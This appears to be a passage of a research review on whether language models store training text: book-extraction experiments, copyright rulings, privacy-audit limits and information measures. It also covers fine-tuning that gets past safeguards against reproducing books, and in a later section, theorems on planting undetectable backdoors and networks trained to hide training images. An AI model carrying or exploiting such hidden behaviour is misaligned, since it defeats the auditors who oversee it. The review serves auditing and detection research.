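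Unmodified GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage across the 81 books and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% coverage on 51 books by 32 other authors and copied single spans of more than 460 words. Murakami's novels do not contain the text of those books, so the models must already have stored it. The same reasoning supports the unlearning experiments that retrained models on independent facts.

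When the researchers fine-tuned on other books by the tested author instead, average coverage was 35.2%. The two experiments tested different books, so the higher coverage in the Murakami experiment doesn't show that an unrelated author's work brings out more text. The 51 books in the Murakami experiment include best-sellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and coverage was generally higher for more popular books (a Spearman correlation of 0.70).

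#### How much of the coverage is copying?

Most of the coverage in the Murakami experiment came from short matches. In the table, the last column multiplies each share by the average coverage of 48.5%:

| Longest match covering a word | Share of covered words | Approximate share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 37% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 2.7% |

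A run of five to nine words can easily be an ordinary phrase, and this procedure gives such phrases many chances to match. For example, if a 60,000-word novel is split into 150 passages of 400 words, generating 100 outputs of that length for each passage produces six million words.

To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues compared the tested books with unrelated books, and with outputs that the models had generated for unrelated books. In both controls, coverage was well below that in the main results.

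However, an output written from a description of the right passage shares that passage's characters, setting and order of events. This makes short matches more likely even if the model has never seen the book, and the comparison with unrelated books does not control for it. Unmodified GPT-4o also received descriptions of the right passages and reached only 7.36%, but fine-tuning on novels may have increased short matches by making the models write more like novelists. A better control would apply the same procedure to novels published after the models were trained, much as Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's later novel.

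The researchers checked whether more revealing descriptions led to longer copies. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the length of the longest match had almost no correlation (between −0.09 and 0.09) with any of four measures of how closely the description resembled the passage. This is good evidence that the descriptions did not cause the long copies, but it doesn't settle where the short matches came from.

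Short matches can also hide copying. If a model reproduces a page but changes every eighth word, the measure breaks the page into seven-word matches. The short matches that cover 37% of the average book are therefore probably a mixture of stored text and chance. Without them, average coverage would be about 11%.

The long matches are much harder to explain without memorization. Matching spans of at least 50 words from fine-tuned GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. The models clearly store large parts of some books, but 48.5% is not a reliable estimate of how much of an average book they store.

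When each GPT-4o output was compared with the whole book, 39.9% of the matches longer than 20 words came from a different passage than the one in the prompt. A standard test would have missed these matches because it compares each output only with the expected passage.

#### Where the models may have learned the books

Eighty of the 81 books appear in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. Liu and colleagues take this and the length of the copied spans as strong circumstantial evidence that developers trained on complete books. They also searched two public web datasets, which total more than eight trillion tokens, for the longest copied spans. About 90% of the spans over 150 words had no exact match.

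That figure overstates the evidence that the model was trained on complete books. When the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of those spans were still missing, so much of the text was available on the web in slightly altered form. This affects conclusions about how a developer obtained a book, but the model stores the text whichever source it came from.

#### Woolf's novels and synthetic stories

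To find out why fine-tuning worked, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and on machine-written stories, then tested how much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* could be extracted. Training on Woolf's novels brought out about as much of the book as training on Murakami's had. Training on the machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long copied passages.

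Practising the writing task was therefore not enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works by reactivating text from pretraining, and that it requires material that was already in the models' pretraining data. Woolf's novels almost certainly were, unlike the machine-written stories.

That explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differ in style. Perhaps fine-tuning on literary prose leads a model to reproduce other literary prose, whether or not it has seen the fine-tuning text before. Fine-tuning on new novels by human authors would distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also compared the two sets on only one book.

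#### The same model before and after alignment

Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct test of what alignment does, because Meta has released its weights from before and after alignment. Liu and colleagues measured the same books at each stage. The *base model*, the version before alignment, reached a coverage of 92.0% and produced up to 2,680 words in a row. Coverage was 10.5–24.5% in the aligned model and rose to 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was all in English.

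The fine-tuning data contained none of the tested text, so the long passages that the model reproduced afterward must still have been stored in the aligned weights. Alignment had suppressed those passages without removing them. The highest coverage after fine-tuning was below the base model's 92.0%. Further training may have removed the rest, or the fine-tuned model may store it in a form that this procedure does not extract.

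### How negative results enter disputes

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google similarly said that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model. Liu and colleagues quote both statements and argue that their own results contradict them.

The statements are correct if a copy means a separate file, since nobody can point to the part of a model that contains a particular book. OpenAI also described its models as large strings of numbers that software interprets, but this is also true of an e-book, so the description doesn't show whether the weights encode a book's text.

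Low extraction rates also appear in arguments about privacy. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a policy paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that regulators should not treat models as stores of personal records. It cites standard tests in which recent models reproduced about 1–4% of the passages. It also cites the 604 memorized sequences that researchers confirmed among more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2.

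Stout defines memorization as the reproduction of training text in a model's output. Under that definition, a model that stores a passage but doesn't reproduce it has not memorized it, so a low memorization rate cannot show that the model stores little. The GPT-2 figure also counts only what the researchers confirmed by hand, and they described it as a lower bound.

A model can store a large amount of text even when only a small share of its output is memorized. When Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, only 0.22% of them belonged to sequences found in the training data, but the output contained 591,475 different memorized sequences. Generating 500 times as much text brought the total to more than 30 million.

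Stout's argument is more convincing about disclosure. The paper notes that US privacy law generally imposes liability for disclosing, using or accessing personal data, so how often a product reveals such data is relevant. But that rate should come from tests that target personal data, and most of the cited tests use ordinary text.

Failed tests may also matter in copyright law, because Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this functional approach unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Lemley has represented the defendants in some of the cases they discuss.) The US Copyright Office takes the stricter view that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper note that it cites no case in support.

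Under a functional approach, the answer could depend on which version of a model a court considers. Unmodified GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books, while a fine-tuned version reproduced most of *Coraline*. OpenAI sold the fine-tuning service the researchers used. A court would have to decide whether extraction is still "straightforward" when a customer must first fine-tune the model.

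### What courts have taken the tests to show

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court treated successful extraction as proof of storage. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, very simple questions were enough to get the lyrics from the model. The court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model.

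The court held that both memorization in the models and reproduction in the outputs infringed copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

In *GEMA v Suno*, the July 2026 case about an AI music generator, GEMA needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan", according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026). The other songs took between 4 and 14 prompts. If a matching output appears about once in 176 attempts, a tester who stopped after ten attempts would have a 94% chance of finding no match.

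The court did not treat the failed attempts as evidence against storage, but it did count them against GEMA's separate claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand. GEMA lost that claim because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song can't get it at a time of their choosing. On market harm, the court reasoned that even one similar song in every 176 attempts would have a significant effect, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in a single month.

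Suno argued that its weights contained only general statistical patterns and that GEMA's complex prompting had caused the similarities, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). The court rejected both arguments. The case was about the music, and the prompts contained the lyrics but no melody or harmony, so they did not supply the melodies that the model reproduced.

Still, choosing the closest of 176 outputs makes an accidental resemblance more likely, and using the original lyrics may push the rhythm towards the original song. The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. GEMA could have measured the risk of coincidence by making the same number of attempts with similar songs that Suno had not trained on. The judges did not extend their finding to all models, writing that "Not all models memorize their training data", as PPC Land reports.

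In 2025, US courts found in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta* that training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Liu and colleagues write that a key factor was the lack of evidence that the models had reproduced the books in their outputs. Neither court decided whether the weights contained copies. The Munich court distinguished both cases from Suno's because GEMA had produced recognizable copies.

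Testing a product with its safeguards on is appropriate for part of the fair-use question, because one factor is the effect on the market for the original work, which depends on what users can get from the product. The US Copyright Office also gives weight to effective safeguards against reproducing protected text. Liu and colleagues argue that their results weaken a defence based on such safeguards, because fine-tuning got past the ones developers rely on.

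In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London disagreed with the Munich court about storage, but Liu and colleagues think it might have decided differently if the evidence had shown that the weights retained copies. A different image model, or stronger evidence about the same one, could therefore lead to a different result.

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the disagreement. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using its news articles to train Gemini and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar advises the court that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on these articles. He therefore considers the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*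 (2026), adds a second reason, that training is not an "online use" of press articles.

Szpunar considers it likely that Gemini retrieved the articles from the web to answer questions. Such an answer could reproduce an article closely without showing anything about the weights. His opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges follow it, they can decide the case without ruling on whether a model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it.

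## Limits on tightening the lower bound

Better prompts, repeated attempts, random noise and fine-tuning have each extracted text that earlier tests missed. Several mathematical results limit how far such methods can raise the lower bound. The mildest limits apply to any test with a finite number of comparison texts. Others apply to audits based on a single training run, or to estimates of stored information from samples. The most severe apply only to models deliberately built to hide something.

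### More probes and more controls

Adding a probe can't lower the best score a tester has found, so the lower bound either rises or stays the same. It can't rise forever, because a model holds a finite amount of information. But when the bound stops rising, the tester can't tell whether they have found everything or run out of new kinds of query. For example, a hundred rewordings of a question that reverses a learned fact might all fail, when a question in the original direction would succeed.

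The number of controls also limits how strong a claim the tester can make, since the conformal test with N controls can't certify a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the same p-value formula for permutation tests, which randomly shuffle the data to show what chance alone would produce.

In genomics, researchers often ignored this floor. Phipson and Smyth (2016), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many published p-values were too small by about 1/m, where m is the number of random shuffles. The error hardly matters for one test but can be serious across thousands. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 passages and wants at most a 5% chance of making even one false claim. Dividing the 5% equally allows each passage a false-positive rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which requires at least 199,999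 controls. With 5,000 controls, no passage could meet that standard, however well the model recited it. The tester could get below the floor by assuming that control scores follow a particular curve, but the result would then depend on the curve's shape where there are no data.

### Privacy auditing

In a *privacy audit*, the tester randomly chooses which items go into the training data, then tries to tell from the trained model which ones were included. The result is a lower bound on ε (epsilon), the parameter of differential privacy. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training item changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is small, no one can learn much from the model about whether any single item was included.

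A developer who trains with this guarantee has a proof that ε is below some limit. If an audit gives a lower bound above that limit, either the proof or the software is wrong. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) mentions real errors of both kinds, including faulty analyses, badly handled random seeds and rounding errors.

Audits used to require hundreds of training runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced this to one by testing many items at once:

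1. Choose a set of canaries and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once, on the selected canaries and any ordinary data.
3. Score each canary, for example by how low its loss is.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the guesses, r, and the correct guesses, v.

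The coin toss makes the odds even beforehand, and differential privacy allows the trained model to shift them by a factor of at most e^ε. Each guess is therefore right with a probability of at most

p(ε) = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The guesses all come from the same model, so they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is nevertheless no more likely to reach any given level than the number of heads in r independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p(ε). At a confidence level of 1 − β, the audit's lower bound is

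the largest ε for which P[Binomial(r, p(ε)) ≥ v] ≤ β

If every guess is right, this probability is simply p(ε) multiplied by itself r times. For 100 correct guesses out of 100 at 95% confidence, the tester solves p(ε)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p(ε) = 0.9705 and

ε = ln(0.9705 / 0.0295) ≈ 3.49

The same calculation for other perfect scores gives:

| Correct guesses | Probability p(ε) | Lower bound on ε |
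|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| 100 out of 100 | 97.0% | 3.49 |
| 1,000 out of 1,000 | 99.7% | 5.81 |
| 10,000 out of 10,000 | 99.97% | 8.11 |

These are the highest bounds the method can give for each number of guesses, whatever the true value of ε. A program that published its entire training set would have an infinite ε, but an audit with 100 guesses would still give a lower bound of only 3.49. For large r, the bound is about ln(r/3), so making ten times as many guesses raises it by only 2.3. Certifying an ε of 20 would take about 1.5 billion correct guesses. *UniAud* (2025) notes the same ceiling for audits in general.

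Mistakes lower the bound further. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the accuracy corresponds to an ε of 2.2, but the audit certifies only that ε is at least about 1.6. If the guesses are no better than chance, the audit certifies only that ε is at least zero, which is true of every algorithm.

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier with a proved limit of ε ≤ 4. With access to the weights at every step of training, they obtained a lower bound of 1.8. An ε of 4 would allow an attacker to be right about 98% of the time on each item, and an ε of 1.8 about 86%. The audit can't show where the true ε lies between 1.8 and 4.

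The bound also depends on the choice of canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used an automated search to design canaries for image classifiers. With one method of analysis, these canaries gave bounds several times higher than those in earlier work. Some of the earlier low bounds must therefore have come from weak canaries. The improvement was less consistent at a strict privacy setting of ε = 1, which the paper attributes to the greater noise in training.

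For language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a choice between two kinds of canary. Out-of-place text has more influence on the model and gives a better estimate of the worst case. Canaries that resemble the real data may better reassure people that data like theirs is safe. An audit that uses only one kind can miss what the other would have found.

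### Three gaps in audits from one training run

Adding canaries can raise the ceiling in the table, but Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) prove in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that for some algorithms the bound would stay far below the true ε even with unlimited canaries and the best possible guesser. They identify three reasons for this gap and illustrate each with a simple algorithm whose ε is infinite. In their version of the audit, the coin chooses between two possible values for each record, and the tester guesses which one the algorithm received.

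The lower bound can stay at zero when an algorithm exposes only a few records. Suppose an algorithm picks one of 1,000 records at random and publishes it, so the guesser learns everything about that record and nothing about the others. If the guesser makes a guess about every record, the expected score is 500.5, compared with 500 by chance. The guesser could guess only about the published record and always be right, but a single guess has a 50% chance of being right by luck. At 95% confidence, the bound is still zero after four correct guesses out of four, and rises above zero only at five out of five.

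A second algorithm publishes its whole input with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The guesser's expected accuracy is 1/2 + p/2. If p is 1%, the average is 50.5%, but the guesser gets a perfect score in about one audit in a hundred and does no better than chance in the rest. A tester who runs the algorithm once will probably see nothing wrong. Keinan and colleagues point out that any method with a limited number of runs has this problem.

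**Interference.** A third algorithm takes a list of bits and outputs only their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the output is 1. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every bit except one, and that attacker can work out the missing bit from the output. But the auditor chose all the bits by tossing coins, and the guesser doesn't know any of them. If there are two or more bits, each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the output, so even the best guesser is right half the time.

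The XOR algorithm is artificial, but training also mixes the effects of many items in the same weights. A tester may be unable to isolate one item's contribution without knowing the others, as in the earlier example of a memory that holds only the sum of its entries.

The general theorem shows how these gaps combine. For each item, ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed output's probability under one value of the item to its probability under the other. Each probability is an average over everything the guesser doesn't know about the remaining items. A guesser who has to make k guesses does best by choosing the k items with the largest |ℓ|, and the expected accuracy is then the average of p(|ℓ|) over those items and over possible outputs. This accuracy is at most p(ε) and often much lower.

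An audit from one run can therefore approach the true ε only if the number of items with |ℓ| close to ε grows without limit as the tester adds items. Algorithms that process every record separately meet this condition. One example is *randomized response*, a survey method in which each person gives a true answer with a fixed probability and a false one otherwise. Allowing the guesser to abstain helps with the first gap, since the guesser can ignore records that show no sign of exposure, but a substantial number of records must still be exposed.

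Keinan and colleagues also simulated DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which limits the size of each item's update and adds random noise. The simulated model had 1,000 parameters and a privacy level of ε = 2. With one canary per parameter and 100 guesses, the average lower bound was 0.49. With eight canaries per parameter, it rose to 0.62 because the guesser could choose the clearest cases from a larger pool. Adding canaries beyond a certain point reduced the bound because they interfered with one another.

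Even a guesser who was right as often as ε = 2 allows, about 88% of the time, would have certified a lower bound of only about 1.5, so the number of guesses explains part of the shortfall. Interference between canaries can't explain the rest when each canary had its own parameter. A more likely cause is that noisy training seldom produces an output as revealing as the worst case.

The researchers propose reducing interference by telling the guesser the right answer after each guess. The audit remains valid, and the guesser can subtract the effects of canaries it already knows about. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with a single training step, the ordinary audit's bound fell once there were more than five canaries per parameter, while the new method's bound kept rising.

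### Repeated runs and better analysis

The older auditing method avoids the three gaps. The tester chooses two training sets that differ in one item, trains on each many times, and guesses from each result which set produced it. Keinan and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, with the right pair of training sets and enough runs, the bound approaches the true ε. For the XOR algorithm, changing one bit always changes the output, so the tester always guesses correctly.

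Tightening the lower bound is difficult because it can take many runs. If an algorithm publishes its input only 1% of the time, about 10,000 runs produce 100 revealing outputs, and 100 correct guesses certify a lower bound of 3.49 on ε. If an algorithm publishes one of 1,000 records, the record that differs appears about once in 1,000 runs, so the same bound takes about 100,000 runs. In practice, useful bounds usually require hundreds or thousands of runs, which is too expensive for a large language model.

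Work published in 2025 improved one-run audits by changing how they turn guesses into a bound. Earlier methods gave loose bounds even for the *Gaussian mechanism*, one of the simplest private algorithms, which adds normally distributed noise to a number. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* attributes much of this looseness to describing privacy with a single ε and a small allowance for failure, δ. A full *trade-off curve* contains more information because it gives the lowest possible rate of misses for each rate of false alarms. The paper used the curve to obtain tight bounds for several private algorithms.

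According to *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), those tight results required the guesses to be independent. This later paper removes that requirement. It also accounts for the tester reporting only the most confident guesses, which should be more accurate than average by an amount that depends on the trade-off curve. It reports tight bounds from one run for the Gaussian mechanism, and for a version that first takes a random sample of the data, as DP-SGD does.

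*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces yes-or-no guesses with the sum of the raw signals. Counting guesses loses information because a canary that barely passes the threshold counts the same as one that passes it easily. When the auditor can see every step of DP-SGD, the sum roughly follows a normal curve, and using it gives a tighter bound.

These papers are consistent with the three gaps. For some important algorithms, they get a stronger bound from evidence that was already available. But no analysis can get a positive bound from one run of the XOR algorithm when the guesser knows none of the bits, because the guesses contain no information.

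All these audits also require control over the training data. A tester who receives a finished model can't randomly choose which examples it was trained on. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method that does not need random inclusion. Without random inclusion, the tester has to account for differences between members and non-members that have nothing to do with the model, the problem that spoiled WikiMIA.

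### Measuring stored information from samples

A tester might try to measure how much information a model retains about a text, instead of asking whether it retains the text. Deeb and Roger define removal using mutual information, and a large value would show that a lot remains.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on such measurements. Suppose a method takes N independent samples of a pair of variables and returns a lower bound on their mutual information. Suppose also that the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution of those variables. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that

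bound ≤ 2 ln N + 5

With 1,000 samples, the bound will almost never exceed 18.8 nats (27 bits, at about 1.44 bits per nat), and with a million samples it will almost never exceed 32.6 nats (47 bits). In Deeb and Roger's setting, each sample would be a separate model trained on different content.

A 64-token passage with a loss of 3 nats per token contains 192 nats. A method of this kind would need about 4 × 10⁴⁰ samples to certify that much mutual information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the general point that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the amount of information.

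The proof relies on the fact that a small sample can't reliably distinguish an endless supply of values from a large finite pool. If a tester draws 1,000 values and they are all different, the supply might be endless, or it might be a pool of a few hundred million, since 1,000 draws from such a pool will rarely include a repeat. In general, a tester with N draws can't rule out a pool whose size is some multiple of N². A variable with that many possible values carries at most the logarithm of that number in information, which is 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that has to be right for every distribution must allow for the finite pool, so it can't report a lower bound above that amount.

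This limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, and a tester who designs the experiment can often avoid it. Suppose the tester plants a random ten-digit number in the training data of each of 100 models, and every model later reproduces its number. The tester knows that each number had 10¹⁰ equally likely values. At 95% confidence, the true error rate is below 3%. Given that error rate, Fano's inequality, which the unlearning experiments also used, implies that at least 32 of the possible 33.2 bits are stored. A method that assumed nothing about the distribution could not reliably report more than 20.5 bits from 100 samples.

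McAllester and Stratos suggest another way to avoid the limit, which is to give up the guarantee. Their estimator measures two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It gave realistic results in their experiments, but it can err in either direction, so its output is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

The theorem limits what a tester can prove about large amounts of stored information. A low certified lower bound may only reflect the number of samples, so it isn't evidence that a model stores little.

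### Information that a bounded observer can use

Mutual information also has a conceptual problem, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages in principle contain full information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are almost useless to an analyst who can't break the code.

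Xu and colleagues measure what a particular observer can use. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the observer, such as all linear classifiers. The observer's uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any rule in V achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

*Usable information* is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from seeing X:

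I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, it can be much lower.

Suppose a model stores a secret bit as the XOR of two random internal values, each 0 or 1. A linear classifier that reads both values can do no better than guess, so the usable information for that classifier is zero. A rule that checks whether the two values differ always recovers the bit, so the usable information for an observer with that rule is one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that highly nonlinear encodings can hold a lot of information, little of which is usable.

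Many classifiers trained on a model's activations are linear, and when one fails, it shows only that the information is not available in linear form. Expanding the set of rules an observer can use can never increase the observer's uncertainty about the secret given the weights, for the same reason that adding probes can't reduce the best score.

Computation can also create usable information, although it can't increase ordinary mutual information. Decoding a message adds nothing to its contents, but makes them available to a reader who could not have decoded it. Fine-tuning on unrelated facts may similarly put content that unlearning had suppressed into a form that an ordinary question can elicit.

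Usable information can depend on the direction of prediction. Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the input may be very useful for predicting the output while the output is useless for predicting the input. The failure of language models on reversed questions is a less extreme case of the same asymmetry.

A tester who fixes V in advance can estimate usable information reliably from a moderate sample, unlike mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the error is usually proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many samples halve it. Because the margin of error extends both above and below the estimate, the tester can put an upper limit on what any rule in V could extract, which a list of failed probes cannot do.

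The limit applies only to the chosen set of rules, V. If V contains only linear classifiers, the result does not cover an attacker with a deeper network or with new fine-tuning data. A larger V covers more attackers but weakens the guarantee, because a flexible set of rules can fit accidental patterns in the sample. If V includes every possible rule, the tester is again measuring mutual information.

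### Models built to conceal

Cryptographers have shown that someone who controls training can use these limits on computation to hide things from a tester. The main results, most of them for classifiers, concern *backdoors*, hidden behaviour that a trainer plants in a model and can trigger with a secret key. For example, a bank might hire an outside company to build a model for approving loans, and the company could secretly keep the ability to get any application approved by altering it slightly.

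Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define two levels of concealment. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test can find it by querying the model. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient test can find it even with a complete description of the model, including its weights. "Efficient" here means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the second level to more kinds of model:

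| Result | What the tester can see | Models covered | Assumption behind the concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers to queries | Any classifier | Standard cryptography |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Two special types of simple network | Certain mathematical problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights and design | Any network that its developer scrambles before release | A powerful form of program scrambling exists |
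| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and design | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some other restrictions | None |

In the black-box case, a tester without the key can't find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers, unless they run more queries than any computer could handle. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training, such as fine-tuning.

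Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest form of concealment, which holds regardless of the tester's computing power. Altered and honest models have almost the same distribution of weights, so no test can tell them apart much better than chance. A tester with unlimited time could find the special inputs that the trainer knows about, but honest models of this type contain such inputs too, so finding one would not show that anyone had tampered with the model.

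The restrictions exclude most models in use today, because language models don't normally have a fixed random first layer and developers don't scramble them cryptographically before release. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models under a further assumption, but they describe their methods as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that approach too inefficient to be practical.

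These theorems concern control over a model's output, not stored training text, although a trainer who can hide a response to a secret key could perhaps make that response a passage of training text. Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023), in *Transpose Attack*, demonstrated hidden storage of training data directly, using image classifiers.

A classifier normally takes an image and returns a label, such as which handwritten digit the image shows. Amit and colleagues trained networks to classify images when run forwards and to reproduce particular training images when run backwards, using the same weights with the layers in reverse order. The reversed network takes an index number and returns the corresponding image.

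One small network stored all 60,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Another, which appeared to be a facial-feature classifier, stored at least 21,200 good-quality photographs of 800 people. The stored images were accurate enough to train new models. A digit classifier trained on 30,000 recovered images was right 98.19% of the time, compared with 98.44% for one trained on the originals.

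Testing these networks in the normal way reveals only labels. No input could make the digit classifier display a training image, because it can only output one of ten digits. A membership test might show that the network was trained on a certain image, but not that its weights contain a copy.

This kind of hiding is easier to detect than the backdoors in the theorems. Amit and colleagues propose a detector that runs the network in reverse and searches for an input that produces something resembling an image from the dataset. If the search succeeds, the network was probably trained in both directions. The detector works because the reversed weights of a normally trained network lack the consistency that two-way training produces. But the tester has to think of running the network in reverse.

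The theorems and the reversed networks prove that concealment is possible, but not that ordinary training causes it. In each case, someone changed the training to hide something. The theorems require a trainer who plants a backdoor and keeps the key, and the reversed networks had a second training objective that rewarded them for reproducing images. Ordinary training includes neither, and nothing in it trains a network to run well backwards.

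The results show that no efficient procedure can examine an arbitrary model and certify that it contains nothing hidden, because some models would pass and still contain something. This is a remote concern for a developer checking its own model after controlling the training, but an outside auditor has more reason to worry if the developer could gain from hiding what the model stores.

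## Evidence that can support a claim of absence

To claim that a model does not store a text, a developer needs an upper bound that covers every query, including the ones nobody has tried. This is a number u for which

max S(x, q) over Q ≤ u

Questioning the finished model can't show that content is absent, but facts about how the developer made the model sometimes can. If a text had no effect on the weights, no query can reveal anything that came from it. If the effect was small, that limits what any query can reveal from the text.

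### Leaving the text out of training

The simplest upper bound comes from never training on the text. Let x be the text and R all the data that the developer did use. Then

P(weights | R, x) = P(weights | R)

so the weights hold no information about x beyond what R already contains. This is true for every prompt, every way of reading the activations and every later round of fine-tuning that does not itself supply x. A novel written after the developer finished collecting data is the clearest case.

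The weak point is R, which may contain the text in another form, as it did for some of the Wikipedia controls dated 2024. To rule this out, the developer has to search the training data, and a search, like a probe, can miss text. An exact search fails on text that differs only in capitals or punctuation, as happened with the spans copied from copyrighted books. Translations, bad scans and close paraphrases are even harder to find. Developers also train on text that other models wrote, and those models may have memorized x.

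A model trained without a document can still work out some of the document's facts from other text, such as an email address from a person's name. The bound therefore covers only information that the document alone could have supplied.

### Retraining without it

If the text was already in the training data, the developer can train a new model from scratch on everything else. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to check unlearning, classes this as *exact unlearning*, which requires the new model to have the same distribution as one trained only on the remaining data. The upper bound is then the same as if the developer had never used the text.

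Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so some developers prepare for deletions in advance. The best-known scheme, SISA, splits the data into separate *shards*, trains a sub-model on each and combines the results. Deleting a text then requires retraining only the sub-models that were trained on it. With 20 shards, deleting a text that appears once takes about a twentieth of the compute of full retraining. But 25 copies scattered at random would land in about 14 or 15 shards, so most of the saving disappears for heavily repeated texts, which a model is most likely to memorize.

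The new model must also start from random weights, because in the clean-teacher experiment, a network that started from the old weights kept a trace of the memorized strings. Training a new model on the old model's output could also reintroduce the text.

Even proper retraining without the deleted data does not remove what the remaining data implies. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) deleted the smoking column from a dataset and retrained a model that predicts heart disease. Two standard measures suggested that smoking no longer had much influence, but the paper's own tests found that it still had a substantial effect through blood pressure and body mass index, which are related to smoking. The data was a partly synthetic table, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models, but the same thing could easily happen in them. After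 a developer deletes a letter that gives a patient's diagnosis, the model may still infer the diagnosis from a prescription in another document.

Exact unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an outsider also cannot confirm it from a single set of weights, which does not show how it was produced. The outsider has to trust the developer's records or watch the retraining.

### Limits on total storage

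A model with a finite number of weights can hold only a finite amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* estimates this limit by training small GPT-style models on random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured how many bits each model saved in encoding its training sequences, and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

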